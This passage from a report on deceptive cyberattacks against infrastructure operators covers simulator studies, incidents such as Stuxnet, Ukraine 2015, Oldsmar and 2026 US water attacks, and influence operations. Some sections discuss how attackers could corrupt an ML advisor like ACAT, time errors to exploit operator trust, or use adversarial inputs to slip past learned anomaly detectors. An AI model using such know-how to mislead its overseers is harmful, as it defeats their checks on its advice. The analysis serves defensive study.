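No controller scored above zero in either run. The scores make their performance look worse than it was, because the scoring rules gave few points for recognising attacks that most controllers recognised and small penalties for missing those that most missed. If the researchers calculated these weights from the same eight people, the average score could not have been above zero however well the controllers did.

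Controllers lost at most 100 points for each missed attack, and the final score was an average per attack, so missed attacks alone could not have produced a score of −391. If Hagl and colleagues applied the rules as published, the controllers must have made many wrong reports, naming either the wrong aircraft or the wrong type of attack. In real air traffic control, a controller who wrongly dismisses a real aircraft as false could cause a collision.

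The simulator also made attacks far too common. Each aircraft had a 30% or 40% chance of being attacked, whereas most controllers will work for years without an attack. One participant said it was hard to stay vigilant for something that almost never happens. Training can teach people what an attack looks like, but trainees who expect attacks as often as in the simulator will raise many false alarms.

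Warnings may help for a short period. In *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (Gontar, Homans and Rostalski, 2018), an earlier simulator study cited by Smith and colleagues, pilots lost some of their ability to monitor the flight during an attack on ground-based navigation, and a warning reduced this effect. IFE's result was different, but the two studies involved different jobs and measured different things. A warning is also most useful when someone has a specific reason to issue it, and people will probably learn to ignore one that is repeated every week.

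In the A320 study, 28 of the 30 pilots thought simulator training for cyberattacks would be valuable. They told the experimenter this face to face, which may have made them more positive. Some also worried about negative training, in which pilots learn to distrust instruments that are nearly always right. Smith and colleagues suggest teaching attacks alongside ordinary faults, explaining how the two differ and being honest about how rare attacks are.

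### Operators advised by a model

An attacker may be able to mislead an operator by misleading a model that recommends actions. Whether this works depends on how closely the operator checks the recommendations. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance for Power Grid* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues at PNNL, 2022) studied trust in ACAT, a neural network that suggests how to prevent overloads and other problems that would follow if part of the grid failed.

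The ACAT experiment had only one participant, a research engineer who had worked for several utilities. The participant solved six simulated problems with and without the tool. ACAT did not improve speed or reduce the number of actions, and heart-rate measurements suggested slightly more mental effort early in the runs that used it. The participant generally trusted the written procedures more than the tool and often ignored its advice. ACAT identified places on the grid by number instead of by the names operators know, and it recommended actions that didn't match normal practice.

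The study did not involve an attack, but an attacker who corrupted this early version of ACAT would have had little influence on someone who ignored it. That protection may disappear as the tools improve, as it did with Swissgrid's autopilot, which operators hardly used when it only gave advice.

Suppose an operator checks a share c of a model's recommendations and each check catches a harmful one with probability d. The chance that a harmful recommendation goes through is

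1 − c × d

If an operator checks half of a model's recommendations and catches 80% of the harmful ones among those checked, 60% of all harmful recommendations go through. If months of good advice lead the operator to check only a tenth, 92% go through, although the operator is no worse at checking and the model has not changed.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, make a similar argument about timing. Their review of earlier research found that people quickly lose trust in a model after a few obvious errors. An attacker who causes errors too often therefore loses influence, but a single error may be enough if the attacker waits until people have relaxed. They supported this with a computer simulation in which more frequent attacks were not always more effective. The simulation represented human trust with a formula, so its results follow from their assumptions and do not show how operators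 behave.

The review also found that people rely more on a model when they have little time. In a grid emergency, a dispatcher might therefore accept advice they would double-check on a quiet day. But people often prefer their own judgement when a mistake could be very serious. A control-room emergency involves both time pressure and serious consequences, and it isn't clear which has the stronger effect.

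Research on attacks against AI has mostly ignored such questions. Fan and colleagues examined a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for 15 terms related to people, which left 5,719 papers. They then used a program to compare the abstracts with descriptions of six topics, such as trust and human oversight. After checking the results by hand, they concluded that only 9 papers dealt meaningfully with human factors.

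The number depends on their choice of topics and on the program, which may have missed papers whose abstracts barely mention people. The list also leaves out most research on pilots and control rooms, because researchers in those studies falsify displays instead of attacking learned models. Even if the true number were ten times higher, it would still be less than 1% of the papers.

### Small samples, volunteers and expected trouble

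The Sandia crew kept the core cool in all four runs with false readings. If those runs had been independent and equally difficult, a crew with a true failure rate of 53% would still succeed four times in a row about one time in twenty, so the result rules out only very high failure rates. The runs were not independent, because the same two people did all four and learned as they went.

A sample of 30 gives a better but still rough estimate. Eleven of the 30 A320 pilots (37%) switched off the collision-avoidance system. Allowing for chance, the proportion among similar pilots could plausibly be between 22% and 54%. The participants also volunteered through pilots' forums, and people interested enough to travel to a laboratory may know more about cyberattacks than their colleagues.

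The 30 pilots knew that the study was about cyber security, but not which systems the researchers would attack. Smith and colleagues think this made the pilots more alert than they would be on an ordinary flight. But each pilot flew alone, with controls that were not specific to Airbus, and 26 of the 30 felt at least somewhat limited by the equipment. A second pilot could have checked the instruments or taken over the radio. Extra alertness would tend to improve the pilots' responses and the other conditions would tend to worsen them, but nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

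Simulators also remove the fear of dying. Durieux and colleagues saw some students do things that would be serious safety hazards in a real aircraft. The students also had no alarms and no help from air traffic control, which might have noticed an aircraft heading for the wrong airport. The error rates in the study are probably higher than they would be on a normal flight, although the comparison between beginners and experienced students may still hold.

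Studies with more participants often rely on students. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) recruited 92 people for a simulated chemical plant and divided them into four groups with different support for handling alarms. Most were master's students, with an average age of 25. Some newer platforms, such as *CAESAR* (2026), a mixed-reality simulation of search and rescue, make it easier to repeat an experiment with a different attack. Its first experiment tested 22 people with delayed displays and recorded their performance, behaviour and trust. Few utilities could spare thirty licensed staff for a week, but a similar platform for control rooms could help several of them pool their operators and run the same scenarios.

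## Incident reports of deceived or mistaken control rooms

Incident reports describe how staff reacted at working plants, where people usually don't expect trouble as they would in a simulator. However, investigators had to rely on whatever evidence was left afterwards. The best-known cases include an enrichment plant where false readings hid the damage, a blackout in which the operators' screens were accurate, and reported attacks on two American water utilities that probably involved no attacker.

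### Stuxnet at Natanz

Iran enriches uranium at Natanz in linked groups of centrifuges, machines with tall rotors that spin very fast. Stuxnet went through engineers' programming computers to reach the Siemens PLCs that controlled and protected these groups. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems consultant, and analysts at the security company Symantec reverse-engineered the code to work out what it did.

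An early version of Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges and played the recording in a loop until the attack was over. A later version changed the speed of the rotors. Langner concluded that this version suspended the plant's control program, so the speeds on the operators' screens stopped updating. Because a centrifuge normally runs at one speed for months, the frozen reading would have looked normal. The same trick would work badly on the town's water tank, where operators expect the level to change during the day.

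According to MITRE ATT&CK, Stuxnet's false readings hid the attack and also inhibited the plant's protection functions, because the malware altered the controller's own table of inputs and outputs.

Iranian staff replaced broken centrifuges, apparently without finding the cause. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, used inspectors' reports to estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. This centrifuge model often broke down on its own, so nobody knows exactly how many the malware destroyed. Iran's president acknowledged in November 2010 that software had caused problems, but only in a "limited number" of centrifuges.

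A Belarusian antivirus company, not the plant's staff, discovered Stuxnet in June 2010 while investigating a customer's computers in Iran that kept restarting. By then, versions of it had been circulating for years.

No operator at Natanz has publicly described what was on the screens. Stuxnet's code shows that it could replay normal readings, and the damage makes it very likely that it did so there, but any estimate of how long the deception delayed discovery is a guess. Langner pointed out that people near the machines could have heard the rotors change speed, which would have given anyone listening for it a check independent of the screens.

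### Ukraine, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, operators at an electricity company in western Ukraine watched a mouse pointer cross the screen and open circuit breakers while nobody there was touching the mouse. Intruders had taken over the operators' workstations remotely and soon locked the operators out. They attacked two other regional companies within about half an hour. Around 225,000 customers lost power.

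The operators saw the breakers opening, and the breakers really were opening, though the operators had lost control of their screens. The intruders later erased some of the computers. At the same time, a flood of automated calls blocked the customer line of at least one company. The calls stopped customers from reporting where the power was out when the control room badly needed another source of information, but they didn't make anyone believe anything false.

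Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours. The intruders had also disabled equipment that carried commands to the substations, so the companies still had to run parts of their networks manually months later.

Deception mattered more at the beginning of the operation. Months before the blackout, office staff received emails with infected documents attached, and some opened the documents and let the hidden programs run. The intruders then collected passwords until they could issue commands as if they were operators, so by December they no longer needed to persuade anyone to open a breaker.

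A US government team travelled to Ukraine, interviewed the companies' staff and published an account in February 2016. The team couldn't examine the technical evidence independently, but the interviews and documents supported one another. US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020 over this and other attacks.

This case is nearly the opposite of Stuxnet, although lists of attacks on control rooms often include both. To the staff at Natanz, the plant seemed to be working, yet its machines kept breaking. The Ukrainian operators knew within minutes that they were under attack. Knowing this didn't help them keep the power on, but it probably helped them decide quickly to send out crews.

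### American controllers in 2026

The FBI and other US agencies provided official evidence of falsified displays at working American utilities in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), advisory AA26-097A, which they published on 7 April and updated on 22 July. They attribute the hacking campaign to a group of Iranian-affiliated actors and link its recent escalation to Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel.

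The intruders reached inadequately protected PLCs that their owners had connected to the internet. They used the manufacturers' programming software, copied the files that contain each controller's program and settings, and in some cases changed them. The agencies had found disruption since at least March 2026 at local government bodies, water and wastewater systems, and energy organisations.

Some trade summaries went further and reported that operators' screens showed normal operation throughout. The agencies don't say so in either version.

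| Claim about the campaign | April version | July update |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders falsified data on HMI and SCADA displays | Yes | Yes |
| Intruders disabled shutdown and alarm logic | No mention | Yes |
| Displays showed normal operation during the attack | No mention | No mention |
| Number of sites | No figure | No figure |
| Harm | Operational disruption and financial loss "in a few cases" | The same |

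The FBI's April version lists only two effects under impact, the copying of program files and the falsified displays. The July update adds that changes to the programs let systems enter unsafe conditions "without notifying operators of the anomalies". The screen may not look normal even when the alarms are silent, because operators may still be able to read a dangerous pressure on it. A falsified display may not look normal either, since an intruder can use numbers so absurd that anyone would notice.

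The statement that "operators see normal displays" comes from Kurt Gaudette, head of intelligence at the OT security company Dragos. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026) quotes him alongside the advisory. Dragos investigates such incidents, and Gaudette may well be right, but his statement is one expert's description of the danger, and the article doesn't tie it to a particular plant.

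According to the update, the intruders at one victim loaded a new program into a PLC. The program kept the instructions the rest of the process needed but added others that overrode the safe operating limits. A similar change at the town's water tank might remove only the rule that stops the pump when the tank is full. The pump would otherwise start and stop as usual, so the operator would have no reason to inspect the program. If the intruder had also disabled the high-level alarm, the operator might not notice a problem until the tank overflowed.

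In such a case the altered program causes the damage, and the missing alarm delays the response. The agencies don't report how long any deception lasted, what values the displays showed, or what operators did after reading them. Their advisory confirms that intruders falsified displays at real utilities, but not that a false display caused anyone to make a wrong decision.

The advisory mentions at least 75 compromised devices, but these belong to an earlier campaign that began in November 2023. A group called CyberAv3ngers, which the US agencies connect to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, attacked PLCs made by the Israeli company Unitronics. At Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, the intruders put anti-Israel messages on the machines, presumably intending the staff to notice them, as they easily could.

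*The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a move from such defacement to tampering with safety controls. It attributes the recent campaign to CyberAv3ngers itself and counts targets in the United Kingdom as part of it. The agencies are more cautious in AA26-097A, where they call the CyberAv3ngers campaign "similar" to the recent one.

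Unit 42's research adds evidence about the intruders' servers, but no second observation of the silent alarms. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) explains that the researchers cited CISA for the alarms, so the advisory, Unit 42's analysis and the news coverage amount to one report. IntelFusions also reports Unit 42's view that the intruders probably connected with ordinary engineering software, which could make their traffic look like authorised maintenance. Anyone watching the network might then have misjudged the activity even if every display was accurate.

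### The water utilities in late July

Four days after the update, a much more visible series of attacks began. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) describes what happened in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, where a water operator found one morning that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working. Crews took the plant offline, the town drew on a backup tank, and the city asked residents to save water. Workers then took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours.

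The Braham operator found that the pump had stopped, and the case reports don't record any deception. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert the FBI issued with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), lists loss of pressure and flooding among the reported effects. How badly a utility was affected depended partly on whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could run the process by hand.

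The Hacker News (2026) reports that the intruders changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords, which cut off the utilities' own monitoring and control. At least one organisation also found altered programs when it compared the logic at several of its sites and noticed differences. This check doesn't depend on the operators' screens. The altered programs are the clearest example from the July attacks of a change that staff might have missed.

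The counts are hard to compare because nobody has published a list that separates targeted systems, possible intrusions and stopped pumps. State officials reported attacks on more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, and the FBI and EPA knew of incidents in at least seven states. A few days later, ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) reported possible intrusions in a dozen states, with no widespread disruption of supply. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* gives the largest figure.

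It is also uncertain whether these attacks belong to the campaign in AA26-097A, because the controllers were different Rockwell models from the ones in that advisory. Intelligence officials thought Iran was probably responsible, and an anonymous expert told McLaughlin that there was intelligence linking the attacks to the Revolutionary Guard. But the US government had not officially named a culprit by mid-August. President Trump blamed Minnesota's government, and its governor, Tim Walz, blamed Iran.

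### A burnt-out pump in Illinois

People can also mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. In November 2011, a pump failed at the Curran-Gardner water district, near Springfield, Illinois, after its SCADA system had been malfunctioning. A repairman checked the computer logs and found that someone had connected to the system from an address in Russia five months earlier.

The log entry was genuine but had an innocent explanation. Jim Mimlitz, whose company had helped set up the system, had been on holiday in Russia with his family that June and had logged in to look at some data after the district asked for help. His user name was in the log beside the Russian address.

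A state intelligence centre nevertheless reported that intruders had stolen passwords from a software supplier and destroyed the pump by switching it on and off. Joe Weiss, a control-security specialist, obtained the report and made it public on 17 November. News organisations around the world then described the incident as the first destructive foreign cyberattack on an American utility.

Federal investigators went to the site, examined the logs and spoke to Mimlitz. On 22 November, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security announced that they had found no evidence of an intrusion. The pump had worn out for ordinary reasons. Mimlitz later told Kim Zetter of *Wired* that a single phone call would have cleared up the matter.

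Operators in simulators usually mistook an attack for a fault. In Illinois, people started with a pump fault, found a suspicious log-in, and never asked how often an innocent contractor might produce the same entry. The five-month gap between the log-in and the fault should also have made them less confident that the two were connected.

The false belief that an attack had occurred in Illinois led to a federal investigation and about two weeks of confusion. It also helped provoke a real intrusion in Texas. While officials were still playing the story down, a hacker calling himself "pr0f" became annoyed with their statements and broke into the control system of South Houston to show how easy it was. He published screenshots and said he had damaged nothing.

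### Oldsmar, Florida

On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water plant in Oldsmar, a small city near Tampa, reported that someone had taken remote control of a plant computer. The operator had noticed a brief connection that morning but was not concerned, because supervisors often connected that way. In the early afternoon, the pointer moved again, and the setting for sodium hydroxide (lye) rose more than a hundredfold. Small amounts of lye reduce the acidity of drinking water, but large amounts are dangerous.

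The operator put the setting back almost at once. Bob Gualtieri, the county sheriff, announced the incident three days later and said that the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and that there were other safeguards along the way. No one drank contaminated water. Journalists described the incident as an attempted mass poisoning, and federal agencies attributed the change to unidentified intruders in an advisory.

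At a conference in 2023, Al Braithwaite, the city manager at the time of the episode, called it a "non-event" and said the FBI had concluded after four months that there was no evidence of outside access. He said the employee who raised the alarm had probably caused the incident by hitting the wrong keys. The FBI then said publicly that it had not been able to confirm a targeted intrusion.

Braithwaite's statement is stronger than the FBI's. The FBI said it couldn't confirm an attack, which leaves open the possibility that one happened but left too little evidence. Braithwaite said an attack probably hadn't happened. As a former city manager, Braithwaite would know a good deal about the investigation but would also have reason to prefer the explanation that nobody broke into the city's water plant. Employee error is the better-supported explanation, though the public evidence doesn't prove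 it.

| | Illinois, 2011 | Oldsmar, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| What people took as evidence of an attack | A Russian address in a log, and a broken pump | A moving pointer and a dangerous setting |
| Probable truth | A contractor on holiday, and ordinary wear | An employee's mistake |
| Time until a public correction | About five days after the story broke | About two years |
| Main cost | A federal investigation and worldwide false reports | A four-month investigation and two years as a leading example of an attack |

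No one has published a financial cost for either mistake, and the water kept flowing in both places. By contrast, Colonial Pipeline's managers shut down their whole pipeline in 2021 while they worked out how far a real intrusion had spread. The greater harm from Oldsmar was probably to public knowledge, because for two years officials and consultants discussed how to protect water plants with a case in mind that may have involved no attacker. The lesson about shared passwords and remote access was still sound, but a utility estimating how often strangers try to poison water could have counted an attempt that never happened.

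The operator was also right to restore the setting immediately, whichever explanation is true, because a setting that high was dangerous no matter who had changed it. In Illinois, too, the district needed to get a pump working before finding out who was responsible. The serious errors came later, when people who weren't running the process decided what had caused the problem and announced it.

### What reaches the public record

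Secrecy keeps many cases from being studied. Kurrant's *Minnesota Water Utilities Hit By Coordinated Cyberattack Statewide* reports that state law makes individual cyberattack reports nonpublic, so officials did not name the affected systems, and only four cities disclosed an impact themselves. Accounts of the disclosed cases sometimes conflict. Kurrant reports that the state health department knew of no utility asking residents to change their water use, whereas McLaughlin reports that Braham asked its residents to conserve water. The department may have spoken before it heard about Braham, or meant something narrower. Outsiders can't tell which, even though the question is minor and concerns a public request.

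The people who describe an incident also have reasons to prefer one version of it, so none of them is a neutral source on how serious it was. A utility may play down an attack to avoid embarrassment, or suspect an outsider when its own employee made an error. Security companies know more than most about real intrusions, but they also sell protection against them. Politicians argue over who is to blame. After the July attacks, the American Water Works Association asked Congress for more money for security across the sector, which its members may well need.

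Successful deceptions are even harder to count. Staff notice a stopped pump, but they may blame bad luck when a valve wears out early. Suppose attackers stop pumps at ten plants and use false readings to hide slow damage at ten others. If staff recognise nine of the stopped pumps and one of the hidden cases as attacks, the record will contain nine obvious attacks and one deception. A reader would conclude that deception is rare, although it was as common as the obvious attacks.

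The detection rates in this example are invented, and the real ones are unknown. Stuxnet suggests that the gap could be large, since an outside company found it through a computer fault unrelated to the centrifuges. An attack can also go unnoticed without false data. In 2025, intruders opened a valve at a Norwegian dam, and nobody noticed for about four hours.

There is a similar gap between the dates in AA26-097A. The agencies associate some of the campaign's internet addresses with the group from January 2025, but the earliest disruption they report is from March 2026. The group may have spent those fourteen months preparing, or attacking targets outside the United States. It may also have been inside American controllers for some of that time without doing anything that staff noticed.

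Case reports show that something is possible much better than they show how often it happens. A single confirmed case proves that intruders can falsify a display at a working utility. But even a good report rarely establishes how much the false display contributed to the outcome, because nobody can rerun the incident with true readings.

### Attacks on a plant's learned models

None of the reports on these incidents documents an adversarial perturbation (a small, calculated change to a model's input) used against a plant's learned model. In Ukraine and in the 2026 attacks, intruders took control of ordinary computers and controllers. Stuxnet replayed recorded data but, as far as the published analyses show, had no learned model to evade. The closest connection to AI is in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026), which reports a federal warning about intruders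 who used AI to write scripts for reaching Siemens controllers.

One reason is probably that attackers have had easier options. Many of the July victims had controllers on the open internet with default passwords or no password. Someone who can log in and stop a pump gains little by first studying the plant's anomaly detector. The reports on these attacks don't say whether any of the victims had an anomaly detector.

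The absence of cases is therefore weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. Suppose one in ten attacks on plants with learned detectors included an adversarial perturbation. Thirty thorough investigations would then have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of finding none, so finding none would be fairly good evidence that the true share is below one in ten. But each investigation would need a plant with a learned model, a record of the model's inputs, and a copy of the model as it was at the time of the attack. No one has published such a series of investigations for working utilities.

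An attacker who evaded a detector would also leave little evidence of the evasion. The detector would raise no alarm, but detectors also miss attacks that aren't designed to evade them. Investigators might find altered sensor data and correctly record it as manipulation of view, without asking whether the same data had also prevented a detector from raising an alarm. Experiments by Erba and colleagues showed that replayed readings can do both.

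## Information operations against executives, officials and customers

An adversary who can't get into a utility's computers can still call its managers, text its customers or publish a frightening video. Recipients may do the damage themselves, for example by shutting down a healthy plant or all using electricity at the same time.

For an information operation to do physical harm, its message has to reach people, some of them have to believe it, and enough of the believers have to act on it. If a message reaches 30% of a city, 40% of those people believe it and half of the believers act, the share of the city that acts is

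0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.06

Whether 6% is enough to cause a blackout or a shortage depends on how much spare capacity the system has. We can therefore infer little about the final result from evidence about one step.

### Hybrid threats

European governments usually discuss such operations as part of hybrid threats. The term comes from military writing about hybrid war, a concept Frank Hoffman based on the 2006 fighting between Israel and Hezbollah. NATO adopted the term in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. In 2015 its members described hybrid warfare as a broad, often coordinated mix of conventional and unconventional methods, open or covert, that may involve soldiers, criminal networks and civilians.

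The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that governments had no solid conceptual basis for understanding hybrid threats or designing measures against them, so it developed one with the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats (Hybrid CoE). Hybrid CoE's *The landscape of Hybrid Threats* sets out their model, which describes a threat by its actors, their objectives, the tools they use, the domains they attack and the phases of the activity. Kawashima (2022) counts 40 tools and 13 domains, including infrastructure, cyber and the military. For example, a state might use a hacking group (actor) to break into a waterworks (domain) and publish the result (tool) so that residents lose trust in their government (objective).

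Hybrid CoE also says that such activities all exploit the difficulty of detecting an attack and proving who was responsible, as well as the gaps between war and peace or between local and national authorities. They all aim to influence decisions in ways that help the attacker and hurt the target.

Critics object that the term "hybrid warfare" covers too much. Defence-in-Depth's *Hybrid War* (2017) observes that writers redefined it for each new conflict that worried the West, until it became "so broad as to be almost meaningless". Libiseller's *‘Hybrid warfare’ as an academic fashion* (2023) adds that many academics adopted NATO's version and its political assumptions without examining whether it fitted what Russia was doing. *Getting out of the grey zone*, a policy paper on European strategy, warns that putting every cyberattack and disinformation campaign under one heading can misdirect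 resources, and recommends analysing each type of attack separately.

Rauta and Monaghan (2021), in *Global Britain in the grey zone*, defend the concept as long as people distinguish hybrid threats from hybrid warfare. They argue that the term is now too familiar to abandon and that it helps governments discuss dangers no single department handles, such as disinformation and weak cyber security. Bahenský (2025), in *Conceptual Quality in Security and Defence Practice*, points out that concepts generally cannot be tested empirically. A concept sorts cases into groups, and it is useful for analysis if the cases in a group behave alike. Bahenský distinguishes this from social usefulness, which means attracting attention or money.

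Rauta and Monaghan defend the term mostly on the grounds that it is socially useful. This gives a ministry a good reason to keep it, but doesn't help an investigator find out what happened at a particular plant. Police can check a specific claim, such as that the people who opened the valve also made the video. The claim that Russia is waging a hybrid campaign against Norway is very hard to disprove, because a quiet month could be preparation and a failed attack could be a rehearsal.

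### Reflexive control

Soviet theorists developed a narrower idea, reflexive control, in the 1960s. Vladimir Lefebvre's 1967 definition, quoted in Klarić and Mandić's *Russian Utilization of Reflexive Control*, describes it as a process in which one party transfers the grounds for a decision to another. *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (Thomas, 2004) defines it more fully as one side giving the other specially prepared information so that the other voluntarily makes the decision the first side wanted.

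To do this, the controlling side first studies its opponent's "filter", the knowledge, habits and experience the opponent uses to tell true information from false. It then looks for a weak point in the filter and prepares information that will pass through it. The attack that Kleinmann and colleagues staged in an Israeli laboratory fits this description well, although they don't present it that way. Their false display imitated an ordinary line fault, and the operator had a reason to disconnect the line because of their training.

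Colonel S. Leonenko, one of the Russian officers whose work Thomas summarises, used the term "degree of reflex" for how far ahead each side thinks. Suppose an attacker falsifies the level reading from the town's water tank and expects the operator to start the pump without suspecting anything. The attacker's degree is 1. An operator who allows for false readings and phones someone beside the tank also has a degree of 1. If the attacker foresees the call and ties up the phone line, the attacker's degree rises to 2. According to the theory, the side with the higher degree is more likely to win.

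Major General M. D. Ionov listed four methods. A commander can pressure the opponent with threats or shows of force, give false information about the situation, distort the opponent's decision-making procedure, or leave too little time for a careful decision. Time pressure would suit an attack on a grid control room, where dispatchers already have to respond to faults before investigating them.

Thomas notes that reflexive control theory applies to computers as well as people. Leonenko thought computers could make reflexive control harder, because they process data quickly and may expose a trick. But they also lack human intuition, which could make some tricks easier. The testbed experiments support both points, since the anomaly detectors caught crude replays but accepted more consistent false readings.

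The historical evidence is weaker than the theory. Thomas's most detailed example is from October 1993, when opponents of President Yeltsin were occupying the Russian parliament building. The security services reputedly let protesters overrun a police communications post, then broadcast a staged conversation between two officers about storming the building and killing the speaker. Within minutes, the speaker and another leader came out and urged the crowd to seize a television station, which gave Yeltsin grounds to act against them.

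The timing fits, but the leaders might have sent the crowd there anyway, and Thomas doesn't report any explanation from them. Claims of reflexive control generally raise such doubts, because an analyst can usually find some earlier message that might have encouraged an opponent's bad decision. Some Russians even believe that the United States used reflexive control to make the Soviet Union overspend on missile defence.

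In *El Reflexive Control, entre la leyenda y la realidad*, Saíz Lasheras (2025) also objects to treating reflexive control as part of a Russian doctrine of hybrid war. The article is polemical, but it makes the useful point that Russian writers on hybrid war don't discuss reflexive control, and that their term for hybrid war means something different from the Western one. A utility that suffers a deceptive attack therefore can't infer from the method that Russia was responsible.

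### The Bremanger dam

On 7 April 2025, intruders opened a valve at a dam near Svelgen, in the Norwegian municipality of Bremanger, and it stayed open for four hours. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Norwegian Dam, Open Water Valves for 4 Hours* (2025) reports that only a weak password protected the web-based control panel. The owner noticed the problem that day and reported it to the authorities on 10 April.

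About 500 litres of water a second flowed out, or 7.2 million litres in total, which the river could easily hold. According to Water Power Magazine, the dam mainly serves fish farming rather than electricity generation, and the attack caused no injuries or damage. A video of the incident appeared on Telegram the same day.

Four months later, Beate Gangås, the head of Norway's security service PST, publicly linked the attack to Russia for the first time, referring to "pro-Russian cyber actors". Insurance Journal's *Norway Spy Chief Blames Russian Hackers for Dam Sabotage in April* (2025) calls the culprits Russian hackers, while The Record's *Norway police believe pro-Russian hackers were behind April dam sabotage* says only that PST suspected pro-Russian ones. The difference matters because someone can support Russia without working for its government.

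ArcticToday's *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April* quotes Gangås's view that such operations aim "to influence and to cause fear and chaos among the general population". The video makes this plausible, since intruders who wanted to stay hidden would not have published it. A larger dam on a fuller river would also have been a better target for anyone who wanted to cause a flood.

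But none of these reports gives the number of people who watched the video or says whether Norwegians became more afraid of attacks on dams. The only measured effect was the flow of water, which the intrusion caused and which would have been the same without the video.

The announcement in August also gave the attack an international audience that the intruders might never have reached alone. But other dam owners needed to know that someone was looking for weak passwords, and PST wanted Norwegians to prepare for more attacks of this kind. Officials can't easily give such a warning without helping to publicise the attackers, although they can at least report how little damage was done.

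### Real intrusions and exaggerated claims

Pro-Russian groups have published many similar claims. The fullest official assessment is the FBI, CISA and NSA's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure*, which the NSA (2025) announced with more than 20 other agencies on 9 December 2025. The advisory covers four main groups of hacktivists (hackers who act for a political cause) and their affiliates, whose targets include water systems, food producers and energy companies.

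The groups do break into HMIs. They look for ones that are reachable from the internet and have weak passwords or none, then change settings, clear alarms or lock operators out. Victims most often reported a temporary loss of view, meaning operators could not see the process on their screens and had to manage it by hand. Some attacks caused physical damage, but none had injured anyone by the time the advisory appeared.

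The groups' accounts of these intrusions are much less reliable.

| What the groups claim | What the agencies found |
|---|---|
| They broke into a particular organisation | They frequently name the wrong victim |
| They caused a major breach | They regularly exaggerate minor intrusions, or make false claims |
| They switched off an operator's screen | The operators may have switched it off while responding |

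The agencies attribute some of these errors to ignorance. The intruders often don't understand the process they are interfering with, so they can't predict what a changed setting will do. They may also try to identify a device's owner only after disconnecting from it, and guess wrong.

In most of these cases, the plant's operators notice that they can no longer see the process or have been locked out of its controls. The groups aim their deception at people who watch the video. A video of a moving pointer and a changed number looks much the same whether the device controls a city's water or an unused pump. The groups also repeat one another's posts, so several channels may appear to confirm a claim that comes from a single source.

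A utility has to investigate a Telegram claim that hackers control its pumps, even if the claim turns out to be false. If the groups have named the wrong company, the real victim may not hear about the intrusion at all. The advisory doesn't report what share of the claims were false, how many people believed them, or any case in which a false claim alone made a utility stop a process.

It can be hard to classify an actor. The agencies think that Russian military intelligence probably supported the creation of Cyber Army of Russia Reborn in 2022. By late September 2024, the group's administrators were unhappy with that support, and they formed another group, Z-Pentest, without military intelligence's involvement. They went from probable state backing to apparent independence while using the same methods.

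### Colonial Pipeline

The Colonial Pipeline shutdown of 2021 is the clearest case of managers and customers turning a computer attack into a physical shortage, though it involved no information operation. The pipeline carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on a company computer. A criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted files on the office network. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, later told the US Senate that staff had stopped the whole pipeline within little more than an hour, to keep the malware from reaching its control systems.

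No evidence has emerged that the malware reached those systems. The company could not have known this on the first morning, and a damaged pipeline would have been much worse than a stopped one. Journalists also reported that the attack had disrupted billing, so Colonial might have had trouble charging for the fuel it delivered. It isn't publicly known how much this contributed to the decision. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and restarted the pipeline on 12 May.

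By then, drivers had made the shortage worse. The fuel-price service GasBuddy estimated that demand in five south-eastern states on 10 May was about 40% higher than a week earlier. It later counted more than 10,000 filling stations without fuel, including some in Florida, which receives most of its petrol by ship.

Ordinary caution can produce a rush like this. Suppose the average car uses 4 litres a day and has room in its tank for another 25. If a quarter of drivers fill up on the same day, they alone buy 6.25 litres for every car in the region, more than one and a half times a normal day's sales. Stations will run dry even if the pipeline is working. Each driver's decision may be sensible, because someone who expects others to empty the stations has good reason to go early.

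Colonial is evidence of how managers and customers respond to a real disruption, but not of how easily an adversary can deceive them. Drivers were right to believe the pipeline had stopped. DarkSide wanted money, and said after the shutdown that it had not meant to cause problems for society. An adversary who only announced a shutdown would have to persuade people while the company denied it and fuel kept arriving. Such a claim might still start a rush to buy fuel if people were already worried about supply, but Colonial doesn't show how likely that is.

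### Faked voices and video

A cloned voice could be more convincing than a Telegram post because control rooms still rely on the telephone. A transmission operator may receive a spoken instruction from a regional coordinator to open a line. North American operators repeat certain instructions back to the caller, which catches misheard words but does not expose an impostor, who will confirm the false instruction.

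In the best-known energy case, a 2019 fraud, the head of a British energy company transferred €220,000 after a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent. The company's insurer told journalists that the criminals had used software to imitate the voice, including its slight German accent. No recording has become public, so outsiders can't confirm how the criminals produced the voice.

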